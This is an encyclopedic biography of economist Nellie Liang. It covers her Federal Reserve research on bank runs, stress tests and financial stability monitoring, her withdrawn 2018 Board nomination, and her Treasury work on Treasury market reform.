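# Nellie Liang: Federal Reserve Economist and Treasury Under Secretary for Domestic Finance

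## How did Nellie Liang come to lead the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability?

Nellie Liang is an American economist who worked at the Federal Reserve Board for three decades and, from 2010, built up its office for financial stability. She was the US Treasury's Under Secretary for Domestic Finance from July 2021 to January 2025. She is now a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington.

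The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, takes part in setting interest rates, writes rules for banks and supervises the companies that own them, with support from a large staff of economists. For most of Liang's career, supervision largely meant examining one bank at a time, reviewing its loans and judging whether it could absorb its losses. This method can miss dangers that come from how firms affect one another. It is prudent for one bank to sell securities to raise cash in a bad month, but if twenty banks sell the same securities in the same week, the price collapses and even the sound banks suffer. Financial stability, meaning the financial system's ability to keep providing credit and payments during a shock, therefore depends on more than the health of each firm. Economists call regulation aimed at the safety of the whole system macroprudential policy.

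### Training and early research

Liang earned a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Notre Dame in 1979 and then worked for two economic consulting firms. She went on to the University of Maryland, where she earned a master's degree in 1984 and a doctorate in 1986. The Federal Reserve's *Research Staff and Resources* lists her doctoral field as industrial organization, the study of how firms compete.

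Her thesis was about oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, in breakfast cereal. She did some of the research while working at the Federal Trade Commission, which held monthly prices, sales and advertising figures for individual brands because it had brought an antitrust case against the big cereal makers in the 1970s. Liang (1987), in *An Empirical Conjectural Variation Model of Oligopoly*, matched brands into twelve competing pairs, such as Kellogg's Corn Flakes and Post Toasties. For each pair she estimated how far a seller expected its rival to follow a change in price. An expected response of zero means that the seller sets its price independently, while a positive one means that it expects the rival to move the same way, which softens competition. From these estimates, she rejected rivalrous pricing and found that the degree of competition depended more on how different the two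 products were than on which companies made them. She limited the claim to pairs of brands, since each company sold many cereals.

She joined the Board in 1986 and began studying the same kind of question in banking. In a competitive market, the interest a bank pays its depositors should keep pace with what it can earn on securities, after operating costs. Hannan and Liang (1993), in *Inferring Market Power from Time-Series Data*, tested this with deposit rates from individual banks and rejected perfect competition for the vast majority of them. Banks in more concentrated markets had more power over the rate on the type of deposit that customers are most likely to keep at a nearby bank.

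According to her Federal Reserve CV of about 2006, Liang spent eight years in the section on financial structure before moving to capital markets in 1994. She became chief of that section in 1997 and assistant director of the Division of Research and Statistics in 2001. Her research moved to corporate finance. *Corporate Payout Policy and Managerial Stock Incentives* (Fenn and Liang, 1999) found that, among more than 1,100 nonfinancial firms, those whose managers held more stock options paid lower dividends and bought back more of their own shares. That fits the managers' interests, because a dividend lowers the share price and option holders do not receive it. *Executive Financial Incentives and Payout Policy* (Brown, Liang and Weisbenner, 2007) used the 2003 dividend tax cut to get closer to cause and effect. It found that executives with larger shareholdings were more likely to raise dividends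 after the cut, a pattern absent in the years when the tax was higher.

None of these papers was about financial crises, but her administrative work was closer to the subject. As assistant director, she oversaw the sections that covered stock and bond markets, institutional investors, nonbank financial firms and the national accounts of who lends to whom. She became an associate director in 2006 and a senior associate director by 2010. When credit markets seized up in the summer of 2007, the trouble began in areas her staff covered.

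### The run of 2007

Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies sell to investors instead of borrowing from a bank. Asset-backed commercial paper is issued by a legal shell, called a program or conduit, that is often set up by a bank. The program owns loans, unpaid customer bills or securities, which it funds by selling paper that falls due within days or weeks. It repays old paper by selling new paper. Like a bank, it holds long-term assets and has investors who expect their cash back at short notice, but it has no government insurance. The main buyers were money market funds, which tolerate no delay in payment.

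Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, studied how this market shrank in 2007. It had reached almost $1.2 trillion by the middle of the year, then fell by about $190 billion in August and another $160 billion by December. The three economists obtained records of every new issue in the US market that year, 693,762 transactions by 349 programs, and added details about the programs from rating agency reports where they could find them.

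They counted a program as being in a run from any week when more than 10 percent of its paper fell due and it sold nothing new, until it sold paper again. On this measure, fewer than 5 percent of programs were in a run in a typical week before August. The share was above 30 percent by the end of September and around 40 percent, or more than 120 programs, by the end of the year. In the spring, programs in a run had often resumed selling soon afterwards, but by December the chance of leaving a run in a given week was close to zero.

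To test whether investors were simply fleeing bad assets, the authors estimated the probability of a run from each program's type, sponsor, credit rating and right to postpone repayment. They added a separate variable for each week to account for whatever affected all programs alike. The programs' features mattered a good deal. Runs were more likely at programs that held mortgages awaiting sale and at those that could postpone repayment. They were also more likely at structured investment vehicles, which held highly rated securities and relied on selling them if cash ran short. Securities arbitrage programs had a similar share of their assets in private mortgage securities (roughly a quarter) but largely escaped runs, probably because their sponsoring banks had promised to cover all their paper.

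The weekly variables mattered too, but only in August and September, when investors also abandoned programs with no visible problems. When the authors replaced these variables with a gauge of banks' reluctance to lend to each other, it followed the same pattern, while an index of subprime mortgage securities did not. They think investors doubted whether the banks could honor all their promises of support at once. Paper from a sound program with a sound bank could still look unsafe if everyone else was about to call on that bank.

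The authors acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a program that nobody would lend to from one that stopped borrowing because rates were too high. But the types of program most prone to runs also paid the highest rates when they did manage to sell paper, so a voluntary retreat looks unlikely. The authors could not test why the indiscriminate phase ended within weeks. Better information may have reached investors, or the Federal Reserve's emergency lending may have calmed them. The journal version, by Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2013), replaces "panic" in the earlier title with "collapse" and relates the findings to theories in which investors run because they cannot tell good borrowers from bad.

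### The stress tests of 2009

By early 2009 the crisis had reached the largest banks, and investors still did not trust them after the government had put capital into them and guaranteed much of their new debt. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Ben Bernanke (2009), then the Federal Reserve's chairman, attributed this partly to uncertainty, because investors expected heavy losses and the range of plausible estimates was unusually wide. The program was the first set of stress tests that US supervisors ran across the banking industry. A stress test estimates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe recession. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. According to Liang's CV, which Brookings publishes, she co-led the program. More than 150 examiners and analysts from three agencies worked on it for ten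 weeks, and the public record does not show which parts of the design were hers.

The tests covered all 19 US-owned bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Each company estimated its own losses and revenues for 2009 and 2010 under two paths for the economy, one matching the forecasters' consensus and one clearly worse. Supervisors supplied ranges of loss rates as a guide. For subprime first mortgages, the range was 15 to 20 percent on the consensus path and 21 to 28 percent on the worse one. Examiners then challenged the companies' figures and compared them across all 19 firms, which helped expose unusually optimistic forecasts for loans such as credit cards. They also ran their own statistical models on loan data that every firm had to submit in the same format.

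A company passed if, after two years of the worse path, it would still have core ("Tier 1") capital above 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets and common equity above 4 percent. Common equity is the ordinary shareholders' stake, the part of core capital that takes losses first.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put losses under the worse scenario at about $600 billion. The implied two-year loss rate on loans was 9.1 percent, higher than any US banks had recorded since 1920, even during the Depression. Ten of the 19 companies were short of capital, by a total of $185 billion measured from the end of 2008. Asset sales, restructured capital and better earnings in early 2009 had already covered $110 billion of that, so the companies still had to raise about $75 billion. Almost all of the shortfall was in common equity. The 19 firms had started with core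 capital of $837 billion, nearly 11 percent of risk-weighted assets, but less than half of it was common equity.

Supervisors normally keep examination findings secret. This time they published the estimates for each firm by name, because a secret test could not have reduced investors' uncertainty. Naming ten banks as short of capital might have started runs on them, but the Treasury had already committed to supply the capital if private investors would not.

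Four days after publication, Bernanke called the early signs encouraging, noting that all ten banks had pledged to fill their gaps by November, but said it would take time to judge the tests. The Board has since credited the tests with raising public confidence, but it was assessing its own program, and debt guarantees and emergency lending were supporting the banks in the same months, so the separate effect of the tests is hard to isolate. The tests also left out liquidity risk, the danger that funding disappears overnight, which had caused much of the damage in 2007. Their influence on later supervision is easier to see, and American Banker's *Fed's Financial Stability Director to Retire* treats them as the forerunner of the annual stress tests that large banks later faced.

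### A new office and a new council

Congress rewrote US financial regulation in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. That November 4, the Federal Reserve (2010) set up an Office of Financial Stability Policy and Research and appointed Liang as its director. Its economists, bank supervisors and market specialists were to track asset prices, borrowing and flows of money, follow developments at key institutions, and analyze policies that might make the financial system safer. They would also support the supervision of large firms and the Board's role in the new Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC).

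FSOC is a council of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Before Dodd-Frank, separate agencies oversaw banks, securities markets, derivatives and credit unions, and there could be no agency responsible for a risk that crossed their boundaries. Liang testified about the council for the Board before a House subcommittee in April 2011. Her testimony, *Regarding the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Liang, 2011), set out the council's legal purposes, which were to identify risks to US financial stability, respond to emerging threats, and end the expectation that the government will rescue creditors of large firms. The council had ten voting seats, two of which were still unfilled.

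The council's strongest power was to designate a firm that is not a bank as important to the stability of the financial system. The Federal Reserve would then supervise that firm and hold it to stricter standards on capital, liquidity and stress testing. In April 2011 the council was still working out how to choose such firms. Dodd-Frank also required the Federal Reserve to write more than 50 sets of rules and formal guidelines. Liang was speaking on the chairman's behalf, so her testimony is better evidence of the Board's position than of her own opinions. In it, she placed her office within what she called a macroprudential approach, in which supervisors compare practices and portfolios across the largest firms and consider the stability of the country's financial system as well as the soundness of each company.

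Her own research followed. By January 2013 the Federal Reserve's *The Economists* gave her current topics as macroprudential regulation and systemic risk.

### Shocks and vulnerabilities

With Tobias Adrian of the New York Fed and Daniel Covitz, her co-author on the commercial paper study, Liang worked out what an office watching for risks to the whole financial system should monitor. *Financial Stability Monitoring* (Adrian, Covitz and Liang, 2013) starts from the limits of the new Dodd-Frank Act. The act extended regulation, but some risks could still build up in, or move to, firms outside the federal safety net. It also restricted what the authorities could do once a crisis had begun. Both limits made early detection more valuable.

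The framework separates shocks from vulnerabilities. Shocks, such as a fall in house prices or the failure of a large firm, set off trouble and are hard to prevent. Vulnerabilities are lasting weaknesses, such as high debt or funding that can vanish at once, that make a shock do more damage. Regulators can act on vulnerabilities before a shock occurs. In slides on the framework, Adrian, Covitz and Liang propose first imagining possible shocks, then finding the weaknesses that would amplify them, and then judging how badly lending and the wider economy would suffer.

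An invented example shows how borrowing amplifies a shock. Funds A and B each hold $100 of bonds. A bought them with $50 of its own money and $50 of loans, while B put in $5 and borrowed $95. If bond prices fall by 4 percent, both funds lose $4, which is 8 percent of A's own money and 80 percent of B's. B now has $96 of bonds and only $1 of its own money. To restore its original ratio of $20 in bonds for every $1 of its own, B must sell $76 of bonds, while A can restore its two-to-one ratio by selling $4. If there are many funds like B, their sales push the price down again, and a further drop of little more than 1 percent wipes out any that have not yet sold. The length of the loans also matters. If B had borrowed for ten years, it could wait, but overnight lenders can refuse to renew their loans the next morning.

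In the summary that the Board published in August 2014, Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2014) name five main vulnerabilities: high borrowing (leverage), financing long-term assets with short-term debt, close links between firms, complexity, and a low price of risk, meaning that investors accept little extra return for taking risks. They look for these in four parts of the economy, with measures suited to each.

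| Where they look | Example of a measure | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Asset markets | Extra yield investors demand on ten-year Treasury debt | Unusually low in 2003–06, before the crisis; low again in 2014 |
| Banks | Capital left after the annual stress test | Every large bank above the 5 percent threshold in 2014 |
| Shadow banking (lending outside banks, with no explicit government backstop) | Volume of asset-backed commercial paper and overnight secured loans | Rose sharply before the crisis, then fell |
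| Households and nonfinancial businesses | Private debt relative to GDP | Flat and well below trend in 2014, though corporate borrowing was rising |

Some of these gauges give better warning than others. The authors also plotted three measures of systemic risk based on market prices, and all three were low in 2014. They cautioned that low readings could reflect calm investors just as easily as safe banks. Their chart supports this caution, because the same measures started from low levels in 2007, just before the crisis, and peaked only once it was under way. Stress tests do not depend on how calm investors are, but they do depend on supervisors choosing a severe enough scenario.

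The authors acknowledged that acting on a warning has drawbacks. Making banks hold more capital will probably make borrowing more expensive for households and businesses. A rule aimed at one kind of lending may work for a while and then push that lending to firms that regulators can barely monitor. The authors recommended steady monitoring with better data, and targeted supervisory measures when a specific risk appeared. When excesses were broad or kept moving beyond supervisors' reach, they thought higher interest rates might be justified. Raising rates to cool financial markets is the most contentious of these steps, since it also slows hiring across the economy.

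The Federal Reserve continued to distinguish between shocks and vulnerabilities after Liang left the Board. The *Purpose and Framework* chapter of its regular report on financial stability cites the 2015 journal version of the paper for the research behind its approach. In a speech released by the Federal Reserve (2025), Governor Lisa Cook again described the monitoring work in these terms.

### From office to division

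On May 11, 2016, the Federal Reserve (2016) made the office a full division of the Board, the Division of Financial Stability, citing the growth in its duties and staff. Liang stayed on as director. The division's work now ranged from research to rule-making and included the annual stress tests and the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that regulators can require of large banks when risks are building up. This record became a matter of dispute when President Trump nominated her to the Board in 2018.

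The Federal Reserve (2016) announced on September 9 that Liang would retire after 30 years. Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke as chair, credited her with helping bring financial stability risks into decisions on monetary policy and supervision. Liang's deputy, Andreas Lehnert, who had helped develop and run the 2009 stress tests, took over as director on December 25. According to the Federal Reserve's *Andreas Lehnert appointed new director of Division of Financial Stability* (2016), Liang would stay on as senior adviser until she retired early the next year. The Federal Reserve's *Division of Financial Stability* (2017), an organization chart dated January 22, still lists her in that post.

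Liang led the same organization for just over six years, but it was a division for only the last seven months, and by 2017 Lehnert was running it. Short biographies omit this distinction. Brookings' *Nellie Liang*, for example, calls her the division's first director "from 2010 to 2017".

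## What did she do at Brookings, and why did her Federal Reserve Board nomination fail?

Liang joined Brookings in February 2017 as a senior fellow. According to The Bond Buyer's *Trump plans to nominate financial stability expert Liang to Fed*, she was attached to its Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy. Her Brookings CV lists three other posts that she held until 2021: visiting scholar at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lecturer at Yale's School of Management from 2018, and member of the Congressional Budget Office's advisory panel from 2016.

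At the Board she had helped work out how to look for vulnerabilities. At Brookings she built on that work by studying how much a vulnerability could hurt the economy and whether anyone had the power to do something about it.

### Growth-at-Risk

A typical economic forecast is a single number, such as growth of 2 percent next year, which can stay the same while the danger of a deep recession rises. Liang estimated the low end of the range of possible growth with Tobias Adrian, who had moved from the New York Fed to the IMF, and three other economists. *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues, 2018) defines Growth-at-Risk as the fifth percentile of the forecast distribution of GDP growth. If it is −2 percent, there is a 5 percent chance that growth will be lower than −2 percent, so a higher figure means less risk.

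The sample covers 11 advanced economies, most of them from 1973 to 2017. For each country, the economists built an index of financial conditions from up to 17 indicators, such as the extra yield on corporate bonds and the volatility of share prices. Conditions are loose when borrowing is cheap and markets are calm. The "term structure" in the title is the set of estimates for every horizon from one to twelve quarters ahead.

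An ordinary regression fits a line through the average outcome. The authors used quantile regression, which weights errors above and below the line differently. For the fifth percentile, each percentage point by which actual growth falls below the line counts 0.95, and each point above it counts 0.05. As a result, about one outcome in twenty falls below the line. Besides financial conditions, the full model includes current growth, inflation, the growth of private credit relative to GDP, and an indicator for credit booms, when loose conditions and rapid credit growth coincide. These booms make up about 8 percent of the sample.

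In the simplest version of the model, loosening financial conditions by about one standard deviation raised Growth-at-Risk by 0.9 percentage points over the next two quarters but lowered it by 0.3 points over ten quarters. A credit boom at the start took a further 2.3 points off the six-quarter figure. In the Brookings version of the paper, Adrian and colleagues put Growth-at-Risk at about 0.5 percent in the near term when a boom coincided with the loosest tenth of conditions, and below −2 percent further out. (In the IMF version, the first figure is −0.5 percent, which does not fit the reported swing of 2.5 points.) The chance of negative growth rose from almost nothing to nearly 20 percent, compared with about 9 percent under equally loose conditions without a boom.

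The estimates showed little of the faster growth that might lead a government to accept more risk later. In the near term, median growth was only about half a percentage point higher than under average conditions, and the difference disappeared after the first year.

The authors think that calm markets encourage risk-taking that later harms the economy. When asset prices are high, capital rules and banks' own risk limits constrain banks less, so they lend more and borrowers take on more debt. The authors argue that the later losses would not be larger after a credit boom if markets were simply reacting to bad news before GDP does. They also found the same reversal when they replaced their index with a measure of banks' default risk and used a method meant to identify causation, though they had data for only nine countries from 1999.

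The trade-off weakened when the authors left out the global financial crisis, so that one episode accounts for part of the result. The estimates also do not show how much a regulator would help by tightening conditions in a boom, which the authors say would take a different kind of model. But the measure lets a central banker setting interest rates and a regulator setting bank capital express their worries in the same unit, points of GDP growth.

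### Committees with little power

For the second question, Liang worked with Rochelle Edge, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. They used official documents from 58 countries to identify who was responsible for macroprudential policy. In *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, Edge and Liang (2017) counted 41 countries with a multi-agency financial stability committee like FSOC. Most of the committees were created after 2010. Only two could act against a credit boom themselves. Those two and nine others could issue "comply or explain" directives, which require an agency to act or explain why it won't. FSOC's power to designate firms did not count as a tool against credit booms, because the council does not adjust it as credit rises and falls.

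Edge and Liang concluded that most committees would help agencies share information but do little more for financial stability. That leaves interest rates as the fallback. In a later version, they added that countries seemed to have put little weight on the ability to act and a lot on politics, including a wish not to give central banks more power.

They then tested whether the design of a country's committee affected its use of the countercyclical capital buffer, which Liang's division had worked on at the Board. The buffer, part of the Basel III international bank standards written after the crisis, is extra capital that banks build up when risk is growing. Regulators can release it in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses without cutting back their lending. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, found that 14 countries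 had used the buffer between 2015 and May 2019. By then their count of committees had reached 47, but they rated only 13 as strong, based on whether a committee had a legal basis, a designated chair, a voting process and some means of getting action.

| Estimated chance that the buffer is in use | Two agencies on the committee | Average number of agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest committees | 50% | 21% | 12% |
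| Weakest committees | 18% | 7% | 3% |

Countries with strong committees also responded more to rapid credit growth, which is what the buffer is for. Countries were most likely to use the buffer, with a probability of 45 to 50 percent, where the committee or the finance ministry set it or the committee formally advised on it. Where a central bank or bank regulator was in charge, the probability was between 13 and 18 percent. This is a little surprising, since politicians are the ones expected to dislike ending a boom. Edge and Liang suggest that a body given a new responsibility has to set up a regular review of risks, while an existing regulator fits the buffer into its old routines.

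Fourteen countries are not many to generalize from. Countries that suffered badly in 2008 might be more eager both to create strong committees and to use the buffer. The authors accounted for the cost of each country's bank rescues, and the differences remained. They took no position on whether the countries that raised the buffer should have.

Liang also worked on *First Responders* (2020), a history of the US response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who had led that response at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, edited the book "with Nellie Liang". She co-wrote one chapter on nonbank financial firms and another on the evidence about how well the response worked. The book is an insiders' account, since Liang and the editors had all taken part in the response.

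### An unexpected nominee

On September 19, 2018, President Trump announced that he would nominate Liang to the Board of Governors. The seat was for the rest of a 14-year term ending on January 31, 2024. Central Banking's *Trump nominates former Fed economist for board role* said she could strengthen the Board's expertise in financial stability. Regulatory Report's *White House sends Liang nomination for Fed Board to Senate* (2018) recorded the formal nomination on September 28.

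Most of the administration's financial regulators wanted to roll back the rules written after the crisis. Liang was a Democrat who had helped build those rules, and Haggerty and Lang reported in *In deregulatory era, Trump picks a throwback for Fed board* that most observers saw her as a departure from the norm. She seemed less unusual beside Trump's other choices for the Federal Reserve, whom an Associated Press story on iNFOnews described as respected mainstream economists or highly regarded people from banking. Beech and Schneider (2019) reported in *Liang withdraws nomination for Fed board seat* that two unnamed White House officials had said her background in financial stability and crisis response made her a good fit.

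Her vote would have mattered because at least four Federal Reserve officials were then calling for higher bank capital standards. The Bond Buyer expected her to be a forceful voice in that debate.

### The argument over regulation

Liang's critics thought the post-crisis rules had gone too far. Republican senators wanted looser rules for banks and lenders, and feared that she would stifle several Federal Reserve proposals to relax requirements on capital, liquidity and oversight, according to The Hill's *Trump pick for Fed board withdraws after GOP criticism*. Pat Toomey, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, told the Wall Street Journal that he had "some concerns about her approach on specific regulatory matters" and on regulation in general, according to Fox Business' *Fed nominee Nellie Liang withdraws board nomination*.

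Critics said the stress test scenarios were excessive because a jump in unemployment to 10 percent was close to impossible. They also said banks had so much more capital and liquidity than in 2008 that a slump of that size had become much less likely.

Liang had answered both points early in 2018 in a Brookings post, *Well-designed stress test scenarios are important for financial stability*. She wrote that a test is supposed to show whether banks would survive a deep recession, so it doesn't matter how likely one is. She granted that stronger banks made a repeat of 2008 less likely, but thought this was a reason to keep the rules that had strengthened them. The government also had less room to fight a recession than before. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates from above 5 percent in the last crisis and now had less than 1.5 points to cut. Federal debt had roughly doubled relative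 to GDP, and Congress had restricted emergency lending and guarantees.

Projected loan losses in the stress tests had fallen from 9.1 percent in 2012 to 5.8 percent in 2017, which counts against the charge that the tests became harsher every year. The comparison is rough because the number of banks tested rose from 19 to 34 over the same years. In *Higher Capital Is Not a Substitute for Stress Tests* (Liang, 2017), she had also rejected the idea that banks could hold more capital and skip the tests.

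She acknowledged that the rules had drawbacks. In October 2017 she said that policymakers should evaluate their net effect on growth, though The Bond Buyer quotes her as adding that "it may yet be too soon to make major changes". *Understanding the effects of bank stress tests* (Kohn, Liang and Wessel, 2019) discusses the review of the evidence she did with Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. It reports that higher capital requirements had led the largest banks to lend less, especially to riskier borrowers, while smaller banks and nonbank lenders had made up some of the difference. Kohn and Liang thought that less credit might be an intended benefit, since credit had grown unsustainably before the crisis. But researchers had not established whether the economy was better off with this shift in lending, and only another recession would show whether the stress tests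 had worked.

The senators seem to have judged her correctly on regulation, the issue that mattered to them. In October 2019, when she no longer needed the Senate's support, she warned in a column that regulators were relaxing rules just as lower interest rates were likely to increase vulnerabilities. Her examples included proposed changes to bank capital and a pullback from FSOC, according to Regulatory Report's *Former Fed candidate warns of 'risky mix' of looser monetary policy* (2019). As a governor, she would probably have resisted at least some of the proposals.

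### The withdrawal

The Senate never gave her a hearing. Her nomination lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2019, so Trump would have had to nominate her again. She withdrew on January 7, saying that a drawn-out confirmation might have kept her "in professional limbo for too long". The Washington Examiner's *Trump Fed nominee opposed by Senate Republicans withdraws* (2019) quotes a White House spokeswoman: "We supported her nomination and believe she would have made a good Governor."

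The Wall Street Journal's *Nellie Liang Withdraws From Consideration for Fed Board Seat* (Timiraos and Ackerman, 2019) instead attributed her withdrawal to opposition from the banking industry, which feared that she would hinder deregulation. Dennis Kelleher, president of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, similarly blamed "Wall Street lobbying" in Bloomberg's *Fed Board Nominee Nellie Liang Withdraws From Consideration*. The same article cites an unnamed person who said that she withdrew of her own accord and that the White House had not pressured her.

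These accounts are compatible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Her own reason fits what had happened to Marvin Goodfriend, an economist whom Trump had nominated to the Board in November 2017. A Senate committee approved him, but after more than a year he had still not had a floor vote, and his nomination had lapsed too, so a long wait was a realistic prospect for Liang. Republican resistance is also documented, at least in Toomey's case, and would help explain why no hearing took place. The calendar may have mattered as well, since her nomination reached the Senate less than six weeks before the midterm elections.

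The banks' role is harder to establish. They had a clear interest in looser rules, but in the quoted remarks Kelleher does not name a bank or mention any conversation with a senator. A single anonymous source told Bloomberg that the White House did not push Liang out. The official statement of support is consistent with that account, but does not show whether Trump would have nominated her again.

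In her email to The Hill, Liang said she looked forward to contributing "as an outside researcher". She stayed at Brookings for two more years. In 2020 she and Pat Parkinson, a former Federal Reserve colleague, wrote about how the Treasury market behaves under stress, a problem she returned to at the Treasury after the Senate confirmed her in 2021.

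## What did she do as Under Secretary for Domestic Finance, and what became of it?

As Under Secretary, Liang ran the Treasury office that manages the government's borrowing and leads the department's policy on banks and financial markets. The office also supported the Treasury Secretary as chair of FSOC. She had few of the powers she needed. Treasury decides what debt to sell, but the Federal Reserve and other regulators write the rules for banks, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the rules for securities trading, and only Congress could pass a new law on stablecoins.

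Nobody had held the post with Senate confirmation since Mary Miller left in September 2014. President Obama's choice to succeed her, Antonio Weiss, withdrew in January 2015. Liang advised Janet Yellen, the new Treasury Secretary, in early 2021, and President Biden announced on March 11 that he would nominate her. She gave her statement to the Senate Finance Committee on May 25, and the Senate confirmed her 72 to 27 on July 15. Democrats held only 50 seats, so at least 22 Republicans voted for her. They may have been more willing to support her for this job because it carried no vote on bank capital rules, the subject that had worried Republican senators in 2018. She took the oath on July 22.

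### The breakdown of March 2020

Her largest project at the Treasury grew out of a paper she had written before joining. The Treasury market is where US government debt is issued and traded. Frightened investors usually buy this debt, which pushes interest rates down. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they sold it to raise cash, and rates rose sharply.

Liang and Parkinson (2020), in *Enhancing Liquidity of the U.S. Treasury Market Under Stress*, traced the selling to several groups. Foreign central banks wanted dollars, bond mutual funds had to pay departing investors, and hedge funds were unwinding trades they had made with borrowed money. They all turned to securities dealers, which buy securities and hold them until they find a buyer. Treasury debt had reached $20 trillion, but dealers' holdings had hardly grown since 2008, so their share of the total had fallen from 10 percent to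 3.1 percent by 2019.

The Federal Reserve first offered dealers loans through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. Dealers borrowed little because they did not want to expand their balance sheets. The market recovered only when the Federal Reserve bought the securities itself, nearly $800 billion of Treasury and agency debt in the second half of March.

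Liang and Parkinson proposed four measures:

- a standing Federal Reserve facility that would lend to a wide range of dealers against Treasury and agency securities;
- serious consideration of a requirement for wider central clearing, starting with a study of its costs and benefits;
- changes to the supplementary leverage ratio, which makes large banks hold capital against all their assets, however safe;
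- more data on dealers, hedge funds and the least visible part of the repo market.

The lending facility was their main proposal, but their own account of March 2020 shows its limits, since dealers that had turned down one offer of loans might turn down another. Liang and Parkinson said no single measure would be enough, and the second and third were meant to give dealers more room on their balance sheets. Parkinson was then an adviser to the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and banks wanted a looser leverage ratio. But he and Liang did not ask for everything the banks wanted. They would have permanently exempted only banks' deposits at the Federal Reserve, known as reserves. They opposed permanently exempting Treasury securities, whose prices fall when interest rates rise.

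### How clearing, buybacks and data are meant to help

Central clearing routes trades through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Suppose a dealer borrows $100 overnight from a money market fund and lends $100 overnight to a hedge fund. The two loans offset each other, but because the dealer has two different counterparties, the loan to the hedge fund counts as a $100 asset under the leverage ratio. At the 5 percent requirement that long applied to the largest US bank holding companies, the trade ties up $5 of capital and earns very little. If both loans are centrally cleared, the dealer owes the clearinghouse $100 and the clearinghouse owes the dealer $100. These amounts cancel out if the loans end on the same day, and the dealer can use the capital to serve another customer.

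A clearinghouse also sets the collateral, or margin, that everyone must post. This matters for the "basis trade", in which hedge funds buy Treasury securities with borrowed money and sell Treasury futures, earning the small gap between the two prices. Some of these funds reportedly borrow the full value of their securities, which leaves the lender no cushion, so even a small loss could force many of them to sell at once.

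Clearing concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, which must not fail if it handles most of the market. Posting margin also costs money. Liang and Parkinson acknowledged the concentration of risk in 2020, which is why they asked for a study first.

The SEC adopted the clearing requirement in December 2023. Liang had recommended a similar rule and worked on this one with the other agencies, but she had no vote. Treasury ran the buyback program itself. Since May 2024 it has regularly bought back older securities, which trade less often than the newest ones, so that dealers can clear them off their books. By April 2025 it had bought close to $50 billion in 33 operations, according to *Testimony for the House Committee on Financial Service's Task Force* (Liang, 2025). She called the program modest and said it was not designed for crises. That description is fair, since the Federal Reserve bought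 about sixteen times as much in two weeks of March 2020.

Better data would have let people see more of what was happening during the selling in 2020, though it would not have stopped it. At the time the public got only weekly averages of trading volume, a week late. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, began publishing daily volumes in February 2023 and, a year later, individual trades in the newest securities. In December 2024 the Treasury's Office of Financial Research started collecting data on repos that two parties arrange directly without a clearinghouse, a segment opaque since before the 2008 crisis.

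### Treasury market reform after she left

Liang left the Treasury in January 2025 and returned to Brookings. A month later, the SEC extended the clearing deadlines by a year. Several Wall Street trade associations had asked for more time, Barbuscia and Gillison (2025) reported.

In her testimony on April 8, Liang said the industry "should not be permitted to delay further". She said action was urgent partly because, if the market broke down while inflation was high, Federal Reserve bond purchases to repair it would work against the effort to bring inflation down. This was less of a concern in March 2020, when the Fed's purchases suited its monetary policy because it wanted lower interest rates anyway. Industry witnesses had other priorities. In ISDA's *Testimony of Scott O'Malia before the US House of Representatives* (2025), the head of the derivatives trade association listed the leverage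 ratio among the issues that regulators still had to resolve.

The hearing came six days after President Trump's tariff announcement had set off heavy selling. In a speech later that month, Liang (2025) compared the number of offers to buy and sell Treasuries with the volatility of interest rates. Offers had fallen, but about as much as one would expect given the volatility, and trading continued. She did not take much comfort from this, because some measures had also looked healthy in early March 2020, two weeks before the Federal Reserve had to step in.

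In *Clearing the Path for Treasury Market Resilience* (2025, updated February 2026), Liang and Haoxiang Zhu estimated how much room clearing could create. Zhu had headed the SEC's trading and markets division when the agency adopted the rule, so he and Liang were judging a policy they had both worked for. They based their estimate on the Treasury repos of the primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the New York Fed, on December 31, 2025.

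| Billions of dollars | Dealers lend | Dealers borrow | Most that could cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Treasury repos | 2,906 | 3,167 | 2,906 |
| Repos already cleared | 1,637 | 1,241 | 1,241 |

The difference in the last column is $1,665 billion. They subtracted about $300 billion for trades between firms in the same banking group, which never reach the group's balance sheet, and estimated a gain of up to $1.3 trillion. Federal Reserve economists had earlier estimated a gain of only $104 billion for six large banks, using 2022 data. In 2022, money market funds were placing most of their repo cash with the Federal Reserve, so dealers had much less lending and borrowing to match.

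The new figure is still an upper bound. It is calculated as if every pair of loans ended on the same day, and it does not subtract uncleared trades that already cancel out because a dealer has borrowed from and lent to the same hedge fund. Liang and Zhu cite research by Samuel Hempel and three co-authors in which about 68 percent of dealers' uncleared borrowing from hedge funds in June 2022 was offset in this way.

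December 31 was also an odd day to measure, because the largest banks' capital surcharges depend on their year-end balance sheets, which clearing makes smaller. *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (Office of Financial Research, 2026) reports that the share of eligible repos going through the clearinghouse peaked at 72 percent at the end of 2025, then settled at about 62 percent. The biggest banks accounted for the drop, while other banks and dealers continued to increase their clearing. The largest firms can therefore clear more than they normally choose to, but they will probably do so only if the rule requires it.

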